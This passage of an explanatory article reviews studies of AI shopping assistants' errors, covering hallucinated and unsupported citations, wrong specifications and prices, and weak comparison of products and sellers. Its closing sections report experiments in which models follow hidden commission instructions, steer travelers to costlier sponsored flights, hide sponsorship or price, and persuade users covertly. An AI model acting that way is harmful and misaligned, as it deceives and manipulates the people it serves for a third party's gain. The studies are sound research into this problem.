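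Finally, the model cites the manufacturer's guarantee page, which is real and concerns the right kettle but doesn't mention limescale. Fan and colleagues distinguish this error from citing a source that doesn't exist or getting a source's details wrong. In their example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA to support the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge." The test in fact requires answers that don't change over time, but a reader would have to open the paper to find that out.

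### How much searching helps

Despite these problems, models usually do better with search than without it. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the section on guessing, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got 95.1% right. Fan and colleagues point out that about 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there was little room to improve.

A benchmark from Google tests memory and search separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

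| Model | From memory | With search | About images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% |

The search test uses different tasks from the memory test, so we can't attribute the whole difference to searching. But the gap between the best and worst of these models is 46 points from memory and only 11 with search. If this holds for newer models, a shopper's choice of chatbot matters less when the chatbot looks things up.

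Even with search, these models failed on roughly one task in six to one in four. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had their lowest scores on the image test, which checks whether a model can describe a picture without inventing details. Claude 4.5 Opus scored only 39.2% on it. These results are a reason for caution when asking a chatbot to read a photo of a label in a shop, although the models are now about a year old.

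### OpenAI's own figures

Companies also publish their own error rates, which are usually much lower. OpenAI reports that, with browsing turned on, GPT-5 and several related models made false claims at rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on three public sets of questions that call for long answers. Fan and colleagues explain that such tests are fairly easy because their topics tend to be well documented on the web. On one of these tests, GPT-5 models could reach a rate of about 1% even without browsing.

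OpenAI first published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% on launch day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) traced the change through archived copies of the company's announcement, which showed 4.2% at 2:23 p.m. Eastern time and 2% by 5:20 p.m. OpenAI also lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance," and it kept changing this metric afterward.

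GPT-6 Astra's error rate was about a third of its predecessor Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the revised ones. A company's single published rate is therefore probably a rough estimate, even when it is given to a decimal place.

OpenAI calls this figure a hallucination rate, and Artificial Analysis uses the same term for the 51% it reports for the same model. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The Artificial Analysis figure means that, of the hard questions the model failed to get right, it answered 51% wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Neither figure is the probability that a model's answer to a shopper's question, such as one about a kettle, will be wrong.

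### Wrong claims and wrong answers

A rate of 2% can also mean two very different things depending on whether it counts claims or whole answers. As in the first section's example of five laptops, small error rates per claim add up. If an answer makes n claims, each with an independent chance p of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with seven claims has about a 7% chance (1 − 0.99^7) of containing at least one error. At 2% per claim, the chance is about 13%. So if a company reports a 2% error rate, about one in eight seven-claim answers could contain an error if the rate is the share of claims that are wrong, but only one in fifty if it is the share of answers that are wrong.

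Errors tend to occur together. A model that opens the page for the wrong kettle may get the capacity, power and weight all wrong. For the same share of wrong claims, fewer answers contain an error when errors cluster like this. If each answer makes seven claims and 1% of all claims are wrong, between 1% and 7% of answers contain an error. The share is 1% if all seven claims are wrong in every bad answer, and 7% if every bad answer has exactly one error.

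How often an answer contains an error also depends on its length. Suppose a new model halves the share of wrong claims from 2% to 1%, but its answers grow from seven claims to fourteen. The developer could correctly report half as many errors per claim, but about 13% of answers would contain an error, the same as before. Answers are quite likely to get longer when a model reasons more before answering. In the legal part of HalluHard, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with reasoning turned off and 920 at the highest setting, for the same number of questions.

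Which error rate a shopper should use depends on how many claims the decision relies on. Checking whether a kettle holds 1.7 liters takes only one claim. A shopper who uses a comparison table to choose between five kettles relies on most of the claims in it, and one wrong entry could change the choice.

### Long answers with sources

HalluHard tests longer conversations, where these errors accumulate. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims.

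An AI judge then takes up to five claims from each answer and finds and reads the source cited for each, including the full text of PDFs where it can get them. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist, its details are wrong or it doesn't support the claim. For each of the three non-programming subjects, the researchers judged up to 1,500 claims per model. For programming, they instead counted a whole answer as wrong if it used a software package or function that doesn't exist.

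This standard is stricter than asking whether a claim is true. If a model correctly states that a kettle holds 1.7 liters but cites a page that gives no capacity, the claim fails. HalluHard measures unsupported claims, and the share of false ones is probably lower. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check on about 120 claims about research, its decisions on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human readers 88% of the time, while the two human readers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

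The researchers tested two models with and without web search. The table shows the share of claims that failed or, for programming, the share of answers that failed.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
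| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search cut the average failure rate by half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. That average combines failure rates for individual claims with failure rates for whole answers, so the three subjects where the judge counted claims give a safer comparison. In those subjects, the rate fell from about 71% to 31% for Claude and from 61% to 46% for GPT.

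Judging by the table, search helps a lot with some subjects and makes little difference to others. The improvements in research and medicine are far too large to be due to chance. In the two exceptions, GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions rose by about two points with search, and Claude's rate on programming rose by about three. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, given the number of claims and answers involved.

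It also helps much more with finding a real source than with using it correctly. Fan and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions:

| Model | Bad source, no search | Bad source, with search | Unsupported, no search | Unsupported, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

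With search, only about one in sixteen GPT-5.2 claims had a nonexistent or incorrect source, but the source failed to support about half of the claims. Most of the remaining failures therefore cited a real source, as in the limescale example. A working link shows that the page exists, but these results suggest it is a poor sign that the page supports the claim.

In the subjects with citations, the failure rate tended to rise with each answer in a conversation, because the model reads the whole conversation before replying and can repeat its own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect sources in first answers turned up again later. The rate fell in programming, where conversations usually began with a broad request and narrowed to a single function or bug, which left the model fewer opportunities to invent things. A conversation about kettles could follow either pattern. It may narrow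 from "Which kettle should I buy?" to one kettle's guarantee, but if the assistant got that kettle's name wrong in the first answer, it could repeat the error in every later one.

Letting a model reason before it answers can reduce errors substantially, but raising the reasoning setting further may do little. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of claims with reasoning turned off, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 only at the low, medium and high settings, and its failure rate stayed at about 45%.

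These models are several generations old, so their failure rates are surely out of date. Newer models did better even within the study, where the average failure rate without reasoning or search fell from 72% for GPT-5 to 59% for GPT-5.2. The questions were also much more demanding than most shoppers' questions. One, for example, required a cited explanation of how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer. The gap between finding a source and representing it correctly seems more likely to last, because a search engine can supply the page but the model still has to interpret it correctly.

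### Obscure things and things that don't exist

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to compare real but obscure subjects with invented ones. Some questions were about real works, such as those by lesser-known artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording but were about artworks and papers the researchers had made up.

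The models gave false answers more often about obscure items than about invented ones, which they were more likely to decline to answer, even though no true answer exists for an invented item. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure title leaves just enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented title leaves no consistent trace, so the model can detect a problem. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more, especially on the obscure items, but the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

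If products work the same way, a chatbot answering from memory is more likely to mislead a buyer about a little-known kettle than about one that was never made. Little-known products also have the fewest reviews and other pages to check the answer against.

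## Errors in product details, prices and availability

The tests in the previous section mostly covered subjects such as law, medicine and research papers. Shopping adds a difficulty, because a product usually has to meet several requirements at once. Each requirement is another chance to fail, just as each claim in a long answer is another chance to be wrong. If a recommended television has a 90% chance of meeting each of eight requirements, independently of the others, it has only a 43% chance of meeting all eight.

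### Products that miss a requirement

Tou, Zeng and colleagues at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, tested assistants on 145 difficult shopping requests, 66 of which had eight or more requirements (*SHOPPING COMP*, 2025). Their benchmark, ShoppingComp, uses real products on the open web, mainly beauty products, electronics and household goods. Experts and annotators spent more than 4,000 hours turning the requests into checklists and looking for products that met them. For a rice cooker for a family of three or four, for example, the checklist required a capacity of about 3 liters. For one gaming mouse request, they started with 34 candidates and found three that met every requirement.

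The models could search Google and open web pages, and they answered each request five times. The table below gives four of the scores. Precision is the share of a model's recommendations that were on the experts' list of suitable products, and recall is the share of that list the model found. In "deep research" mode, a chatbot browses at length and then writes a report.

| | Precision | Recall | Requirements met, per product | Sound reasons |
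|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 39% | 25% | 68% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 26% | 52% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15% | 16% | 57% | 88% |
| ChatGPT deep research | 18% | 31% | 59% | 83% |
| Gemini deep research | 21% | 24% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 13% | 35% | 74% |

The paper's headline score, F1, combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5.2 scored about 18%, while the experts scored 30%. GPT-5.2 found as many suitable products as the experts did, but it also included far more unsuitable ones. Tou and colleagues conclude that the models search widely but are poor at filtering out unsuitable products. Without web access, the models found only 1% to 3% of the suitable products.

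GPT-5.2's reasons were sound about as often as the experts', but the products it recommended met only half of the requirements. A report can, for example, describe a monitor accurately and still recommend it to someone whose laptop it can't charge. Separate automated checks produced the two scores, which may explain part of the gap.

Ordinary requests should produce better results than these. The researchers removed requests that most models answered correctly, along with any that had more than ten suitable products. Their lists of suitable products are probably incomplete, since nobody can check every monitor on the web. Recommending a suitable product that the annotators missed would count as an error, which may be one reason the experts' precision was only 39%.

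The scores also depend on the AI judge that decided whether a product met each requirement. It agreed with people on 81% of these decisions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-5's products met 49% of the requirements, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 they met 37%. The three models compared this way ranked in the same order under every judge, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

*PACESHOP* (Lyu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about AI judges. The researchers took 4,525 shopping answers that had passed automatic checks and planted one to four defects in copies of them, such as a recommendation for a brand the shopper avoids. With a standard scoring prompt, seven models averaged 0.73 out of 1 at telling good answers from bad ones, but 0.50 at checking claims against the product evidence and the shopper's history. A more detailed prompt raised that second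 score to 0.62. The study tests judges, so it doesn't provide an error rate for assistants.

OpenAI published higher scores when it launched its shopping research feature in November 2025. The company wrote difficult requests with many constraints and measured what percentage of the products in each answer met the user's requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products* lists the results as 64% for the new feature, 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 37% for ordinary ChatGPT Search. At those rates, if the new feature recommended five products, about three would meet the requirements on average, compared with fewer than two for ChatGPT Search. Search Engine Journal gives the feature's score as 52%, but in The Decoder's table that score belongs to GPT-5-Thinking-mini, the model OpenAI built the feature from.

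The same family of models did much worse on ShoppingComp, where GPT-5's precision was 13%. OpenAI tested its own product on its own questions, while ByteDance's researchers kept only hard questions and gave credit only for products on their list. Neither score predicts how often an ordinary shopper will get an unsuitable product, and both are about a year old.

### At which step a recommendation fails

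A low score doesn't reveal what went wrong. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, divide the work into steps and list 19 possible failures in six categories. An assistant has to:

- extract the facts from the request
- separate what the user said from what it assumes
- turn this into requirements and preferences
- draw up a list of candidates
- remove those that don't qualify
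- rank the rest.

In one example, a parent wants a car with six seats for at most $20,000, and either an SUV or a minivan would do. An assistant might note the six seats correctly but write "five" in its list of requirements. It might search only for SUVs. If the parent mentions harsh winters, it might treat all-wheel drive as a requirement, although the parent never asked for it. These mistakes all happen before the assistant looks at any cars, so better product data wouldn't prevent them.

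The researchers measured some of the later steps separately. They asked Llama-70B, an older open model, for up to 40 candidate products per request and compared them with products that Reddit users had mentioned in reply to the same request. For laptops, the list contained at least one of those products 95.5% of the time, but the model then chose one of them in only 47% of cases. For headphones, the figures were 57% and 39%. The model's other choices weren't necessarily mistakes, because they may have been just as suitable or better.

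In another test with clearer right answers, each model saw a shopping search and four product titles, one that matched exactly and three that were irrelevant. Claude picked the matching product 74% of the time and GPT-5 70%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some misses may be due to shortened titles or wrong labels, but the saved results don't show how many.

Hallak and colleagues also checked product facts, using 149 requests from 2019 in which a car buyer specified a drivetrain or transmission, such as a manual gearbox. Seven models answered each request three times, giving 3,129 answers. The researchers compared the recommended cars with government records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed that 356 recommendations met the requirement and 34 violated it. They left the other 2,739 unresolved or classified them separately, often because they couldn't tell which version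 of a car the model meant or lacked records for the buyer's country.

None of the 34 confirmed violations came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus, and half came from Mistral-14B, a small open model. This is encouraging for users of the larger models, but the researchers could confirm only 80 of GPT-5's 447 answers. Even if those 80 were a random, independent sample, a model that errs 3.7% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in them. A similar check of headphone connections in 924 answers confirmed 795 and found no violations.

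### What the 86% figure counts

A car's price, unlike its gearbox, can change after it leaves the factory. In September 2026, Product.ai published a study that covered prices as well as specifications. The startup's business is checking product claims against evidence, so it benefits if shoppers believe chatbots get these claims wrong.

The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes a test by Product.ai, which wrote 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses, sunscreen and robot vacuum cleaners. It put each question five times to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. This produced 8,794 usable answers, about 40 per question. On 86% of the questions, Product.ai found a "repeatable factual conflict," meaning a contradiction about an easily checked detail.

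Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported Product.ai's finding under the headline "AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time." But Product.ai counted questions with conflicts, not wrong answers, and a conflict doesn't mean every service was wrong. According to the study's description, which Cawley quotes, conflicts included "spec claims engines couldn't agree on."

Suppose seven of the eight versions correctly say that a mattress is 25 centimeters thick, and the eighth says 30 centimeters all five times. This would be a repeatable conflict, although 35 of the 40 answers would be right. If every conflict in the study were like this, the services would disagree on 86% of the questions but only about 11% of the answers would be wrong. The real share could be much higher. It could also include errors that cause no conflict, such as a reseller's typo that every service copies.

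Some conflicts may not involve an error, since one chatbot may quote the manufacturer's price and another a shop's sale price. Questions that compared two products produced conflicts 97% of the time, compared with 75% for simple factual questions. A comparison contains more facts, so there are more points on which the answers can differ.

Prices are a better measure of accuracy because Product.ai could check them against current listings. Of the 913 prices it could verify, 85% were correct. The wrong ones were off by a median of $300, and the researchers wrote that "there was almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong." These 913 prices come from a small part of the study, and prices that are easy to verify may also be easier for a chatbot to find.

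Product.ai also reported each service's rate of "costly" errors, which was 14% for paid Perplexity, 17% for paid ChatGPT and 54% for paid Gemini. Claude's rate was 21% for the paid version and 44% for the free one. The News International doesn't explain what made an error costly, so it is hard to say what these rates mean for a buyer. If the measure is fair, though, a shopper could reduce the risk considerably by choosing a different service or paying for a better version. Perplexity disputed the criticism, and the other three companies didn't respond.

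### Prices for companies that publish none

The BeSeenByAI study mentioned in the first section tested what chatbots do when a company's website shows no price. According to The News International, the firm asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity "How much does {Brand} cost?" about 136 such companies, with web search turned on. The chatbots stated a price in 78.5% of their answers, compared with 96.7% for 50 companies whose pages did show one. They gave no price more than six times as often when the website didn't show one (21.5% of answers compared with 3.3%), but they still usually gave a number.

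A quoted price isn't necessarily wrong, since it may come from a reseller or a review. The researchers looked for errors by comparing the chatbots with each other. The chatbots gave different figures for 39.2% of the companies where a comparison was possible, or 38 cases. On checking these by hand, the researchers found:

| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
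| Wrong price for the right company | 10 |
| A different company with the same name | 6 |
| Practically the same price | 4 |
| Mistake in the researchers' own data | 1 |

Only 16 of the 38 cases were clear errors, about one in six of the roughly 97 companies where the researchers could compare answers. The chatbots may have agreed on some wrong prices, though. The researchers ran the test once, and their firm sells services that help companies appear in AI answers.

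The companies were probably mostly software firms, although the headline in The News International refers to prices that "stores never posted." The differences involved plans and billing periods, and the chatbots often cited G2 and Capterra, which review business software. Other evidence on missing prices comes from software too. Growth Unhinged, a newsletter, and its partner Profound analyzed 7,600 AI answers about the prices of 100 leading private cloud companies in July and August 2026. Only 57% of the companies had pricing pages that AI systems could read, and the companies' own pages were rarely the main source. The research firm Forrester describes agents that couldn't find a supplier's price and relied on reviews, marketplace listings and comparison blogs.

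An online shop normally shows a price for everything it sells, so chatbots should have to guess less often. For shop goods, the closest evidence is a study by Productrise that tracked more than 2 million product listings in August 2026. Shopifreaks' *Google AI Mode shows products as more expensive than Google Shopping* (2026) reports that when the same product appeared in both Google's ordinary results and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, the prices differed 38.1% of the time. Products in AI Mode were 21.6% more expensive on average. Both prices may have been correct if they came from different shops, but a buyer who looked only at AI Mode would often have missed a cheaper offer. Only 1.28% of the products in ordinary search also appeared in AI Mode for the same search on the same day, so the comparison covers few of them.

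### Where the wrong details come from

AI shopping assistants that rely on old pages can recommend outdated products. Briefly's *My AI shopping assistants are stuck in the past* reproduces an account by a writer considering the Google Pixel Watch 4 and the Garmin Vivoactive 6. The assistants kept recommending watches a couple of years old, perhaps because more people had written about the older models. The problem is worse if the assistant doesn't search at all. An undated analysis by Amplifying found that ChatGPT answered 64.1% of shopping questions using only its training data, though that share may have changed since.

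*One name can cover several versions.* If a television costs $899 in the 55-inch size and $1,199 in the 65-inch size, an assistant that confuses the two will be wrong by $300. Mix-ups like this could explain why Product.ai found so few small price errors, although the study doesn't establish that. Channel3, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, describes a request for men's white sneakers in size 11 for which Google's shopping options included a size 6.5, a size 12 and a red size 8. Versions can also differ in ways the name doesn't reveal. For example, the 55-inch version of a television might have two fast HDMI ports and the 65-inch version four.

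*Missing details.* If the shop's page doesn't give the number of ports, the model may fill in a likely number, as with the matte screen in the first section. None of these studies measures how often this happens with specifications. The BeSeenByAI results suggest it may be fairly common with prices, but many of those prices came from other websites.

A manufacturer may list a television's weight without its stand, while a shop includes the stand. An AI assistant then has to choose one figure or explain the difference. It can also misreport a source even when sources don't conflict. In spring 2026, WIRED tested ChatGPT by asking it to name the magazine's own top picks. According to the AI news site LLMBase, ChatGPT named the wrong television while linking to WIRED's guide. WIRED found errors in several product categories. This fits the previous section's finding that models often cite a real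 page that doesn't support their claim.

A price can be correct in one country and wrong in another. British shops include sales tax in the prices they show consumers, but American shops usually add it at checkout. If an assistant converts a British price into dollars for an American buyer, the figure will therefore include British sales tax. BeSeenByAI advises checking the currency and region as well as the price.

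Availability is hard to get right because it can change within minutes and differ between branches of the same shop. It is also the least studied of these problems. Amazon's chief executive has said that other companies' agents often show wrong prices and delivery estimates, according to Fortune (2025), but Amazon competes with those companies. OpenAI warns that its shopping research feature can make mistakes about price and availability, and recommends checking the shop's website.

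### What product feeds can fix

Shops can avoid some of these errors by sending their data directly to the assistant. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that shops can supply ChatGPT with product feeds and promotions. By March 2026, Target, Best Buy, Home Depot and several other large American retailers had joined. Shopify, which runs the online stores of millions of merchants, supplies their product data automatically.

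OpenAI says this makes the information more complete and up to date, but it doesn't publish accuracy figures. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the BeSeenByAI study, in which the chatbots disagreed about one-sixth as often when the company's page clearly showed a price. A feed should help in the same way, because it gives the assistant a price it can read without interpreting a web page. But the companies that showed their prices may also have had simpler prices, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

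Without direct tests, we can only work out from how feeds operate which errors they should prevent:

| Cause of the error | Would a feed fix it? |
|---|---|
| Old page | Yes, if the shop keeps the feed current and the assistant uses it |
| Several versions under one name | Mostly, if each version has its own entry |
| Missing detail | Only if the shop fills it in |
| Conflicting sources | For the shop's own price, yes; for specifications, only if the shop has them right |
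| Regional price | Yes, if the assistant knows where the buyer is |
| Changing stock | Partly, depending on how often the feed updates |
| Misunderstood request | No |

Feeds should help most with prices, because a shop knows its own prices but usually copies specifications from the manufacturer and can copy them wrongly. However, feeds cover only the shops that supply them. If a small shop without a feed sells the same television for $100 less, the assistant may quote a correct price and still miss the best offer.

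Stock information is harder to get right. When OpenAI announced the expanded feeds, it said it would add more later, including local availability and delivery times. Google already had a large product database and says it refreshes more than 2 billion listings every hour. Yet frequent updates may not be enough. Smarter Sorting, a vendor in this field, covered 100 products in *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* (2026). Some of the assistants it tested use feeds, but it still found gaps in how they checked availability.

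Even with accurate data, the choice of product depends on the model. Manic (2026), in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, gave three Claude models the same 20 products and had them choose 1,980 times in total. The three models never agreed on the top product. Any of their choices might have been reasonable, but a shopper who switched models could have ended up with a different product from the same data.

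## Poor choices of product and seller

An assistant can get every specification and price right and still recommend a bad purchase. It may correctly say that a smoke alarm is optical, costs less than £30 and is easy to install, but not mention that the alarm is slow to detect smoke.

### Products that do badly in tests

The British consumer organization Which? asked the free version of ChatGPT what to buy in 20 product categories. *AI told us to buy these 8 products*, by Morgan, explains that some requests in each category gave no price, some set a price limit and some named a feature, such as fitness trackers "with accurate step tracking." Experts at Which? compared the answers with its own product tests and found a good set of recommendations in fewer than half of the searches they analyzed.

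Eight picks stood out as unsafe, insecure or poor. A child car seat had passed the legally required tests but did badly in Which?'s frontal crash test, which uses higher speeds. Guaranteed security updates for one smartphone had ended in August 2023. A printer used about £108 of ink a year, while some refillable models use as little as £4. Even if one of those models cost £100 more, the savings on ink would cover the difference within a year.

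Better factual accuracy would have prevented some of these poor choices. ChatGPT said that one fitness tracker was known for "reliable step tracking capabilities," but the tracker got a single star for accuracy in Which?'s test. But ChatGPT could have recommended the car seat, the phone and the printer without saying anything false. To avoid them, it needed to look up crash results, update dates and ink costs, and give them enough weight. I would call its failure to do this weak comparison. Some of the evidence is also hard for a chatbot to get, because Which? reserves its full test results for subscribers.

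The article has no date, and the version of ChatGPT it describes is long out of use, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails now. Which? also sells reviews, so it has an interest in showing that a chatbot can't replace them. In a later test, Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about subjects such as money, health and consumer rights, but not about which product to buy.

Morgan gives no comparison with ordinary search, so we don't know how many poor products a shopper would have found on the first page of Google. The ShoppingComp scores in the previous section give some idea of how human reviewers compare, since the experts' picks were suitable nearly twice as often as the best AI system's.

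### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied comparison more directly. The team, mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents order food or hire contractors for customers, and other agents reply for the businesses. One customer, for example, wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

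The researchers scored each purchase by its benefit to the customer:

U = V × F − P

F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. P is the price paid, and V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A $10 order that meets every requirement is worth $12 to the customer. The same order is worth −$10 if the customer required live music and the restaurant has none.

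When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 search results to 100 cut the total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses didn't reliably lead to better choices.

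The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and the third offer almost never. A restaurant in such a market could gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices.

More accurate facts wouldn't help here, because an agent can report the first offer accurately and still buy before a cheaper one arrives a moment later. Requiring it to collect several offers before paying seems more promising. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their market design contributed to the effect of longer lists. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may compare more carefully.

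*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a more recent experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, who tested eight models in a simulated shop and found a related weakness. The models were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost. Suppose a shop sells 250 grams of coffee for $6 and a kilogram for $18. The small bag looks cheaper, but it costs 2.4 cents per gram and the large one costs 1.8, which an agent can't tell without checking the weights. Real assistants also use paid computation for every page they read, so companies have a financial reason to let them open fewer.

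### Badges, slogans and disagreement

Agents also respond to signals that have little to do with whether a product suits the buyer. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simulated shop pages, randomly varying the products' order, prices, ratings and badges. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, agents chose a product less often when it had a "Sponsored" label and considerably more often when it had an "Overall Pick" badge, with everything else equal.

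Sellers can use wording in a similar way. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of claims such as "best-seller" by the price cut that would have the same effect on an agent's choice. If adding "best-seller" to a $50 kettle makes an agent as likely to choose it as cutting the price to $45 would, the claim is worth a $5 price cut to the seller. If the claim is false, the error starts with false web content, which an assistant could check and ignore. But the claim may well be true, and a popular kettle can still be too heavy for the person who asked.

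Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested AI agents by varying prices, ratings and psychological nudges that are known to influence human shoppers. The agents' choices shifted substantially and predictably, even though agents don't have the mental limits that help explain these biases in people.

Different assistants also give different advice. In the Columbia experiment, models often chose different products from identical pages, so they must have weighed the same information differently. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* compared Google's AI Mode with ChatGPT on 132 shopping requests, each repeated three times. The two agreed on the best product only 47% of the time.

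A newer study seems to show more agreement. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* covers tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company, published on November 23, 2026. When one agent chose a product, at least one other agent chose it too 73% of the time. But an agent is more likely to match at least one of several others than to match a particular one. If two other agents each agreed with the first 47% of the time, independently of each other, at least one of them would agree with it about 72% of the time. The two results may therefore reflect similar levels of agreement.

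Disagreement between assistants limits how often they can be right only if each request has a single best answer. In that case, two assistants that agree 47% of the time can both be right in at most 47% of cases, and at most one can be right in the rest, so on average they would find the best product no more than about 74% of the time. But many requests have several good answers, so a shopper who gets a different laptop from each assistant may do equally well with either.

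### Paid recommendations

Companies can also bias a comparison on purpose. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions encouraged each model to favor airlines whose tickets earned the booking company a commission, but left the decision to the model. When a traveler asked for a recommendation, the model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

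Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of travelers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

To find out what drove these choices, the researchers also varied the commission and the traveler's wealth, then fitted this formula to each model's answers:

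P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c_n − c_s)/w + γ × r × c_s)

- σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.
- α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight.
- c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored flight and the cheaper one.
- w is the traveler's wealth, and r is the commission rate.
- β measures how strongly the choice responds to the extra cost as a share of the traveler's wealth, and γ how strongly it responds to the commission.

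Most models took into account that an extra $300 is a large share of $1,000 and a negligible share of $200,000. They responded less consistently to the commission. Many seem to have favored the sponsored flight because the instructions mentioned it, not because of how much the company would earn. Some models recommended it so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. Even when travelers could afford only the cheap ticket, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

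In another experiment, the traveler asked to book a specific flight that wasn't sponsored. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 every time. An AI judge checked every model's answers for false statements about cost, duration and stopovers, and found none. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and concealed the price 21% of the time.

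This is the clearest example I know of bad advice without hallucination. It is caused by commercial design, so more accurate facts wouldn't fix it. Better instructions don't always fix it either. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to act only in the customer's interest.

The shopper may have more success by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that this request, about 30 tokens long, removed the preference for sponsored options in all of them. The paper names harmful sponsored products as an exception. In the original experiments, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71% of the time when the lender was a sponsor, and a table of lenders does little to help someone who shouldn't take out the loan.

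These results differ from the Columbia finding that a "Sponsored" label makes agents less likely to choose a product, probably because the messages come from different places. A label on a shop's page is information about the product, while the booking company's message was part of the model's own instructions.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared paid influence in a chatbot and in ordinary search. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a real catalog, and randomly chose one-fifth of the books to be "sponsored." Some participants used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows how accurately participants could name the promoted books afterward. Anyone who noticed no bias scored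 zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

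People chose the sponsored books much more often when the chatbot argued for them, which a list of search results can't do. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. Labels and a warning hardly reduced the effect of the chatbot's arguments.

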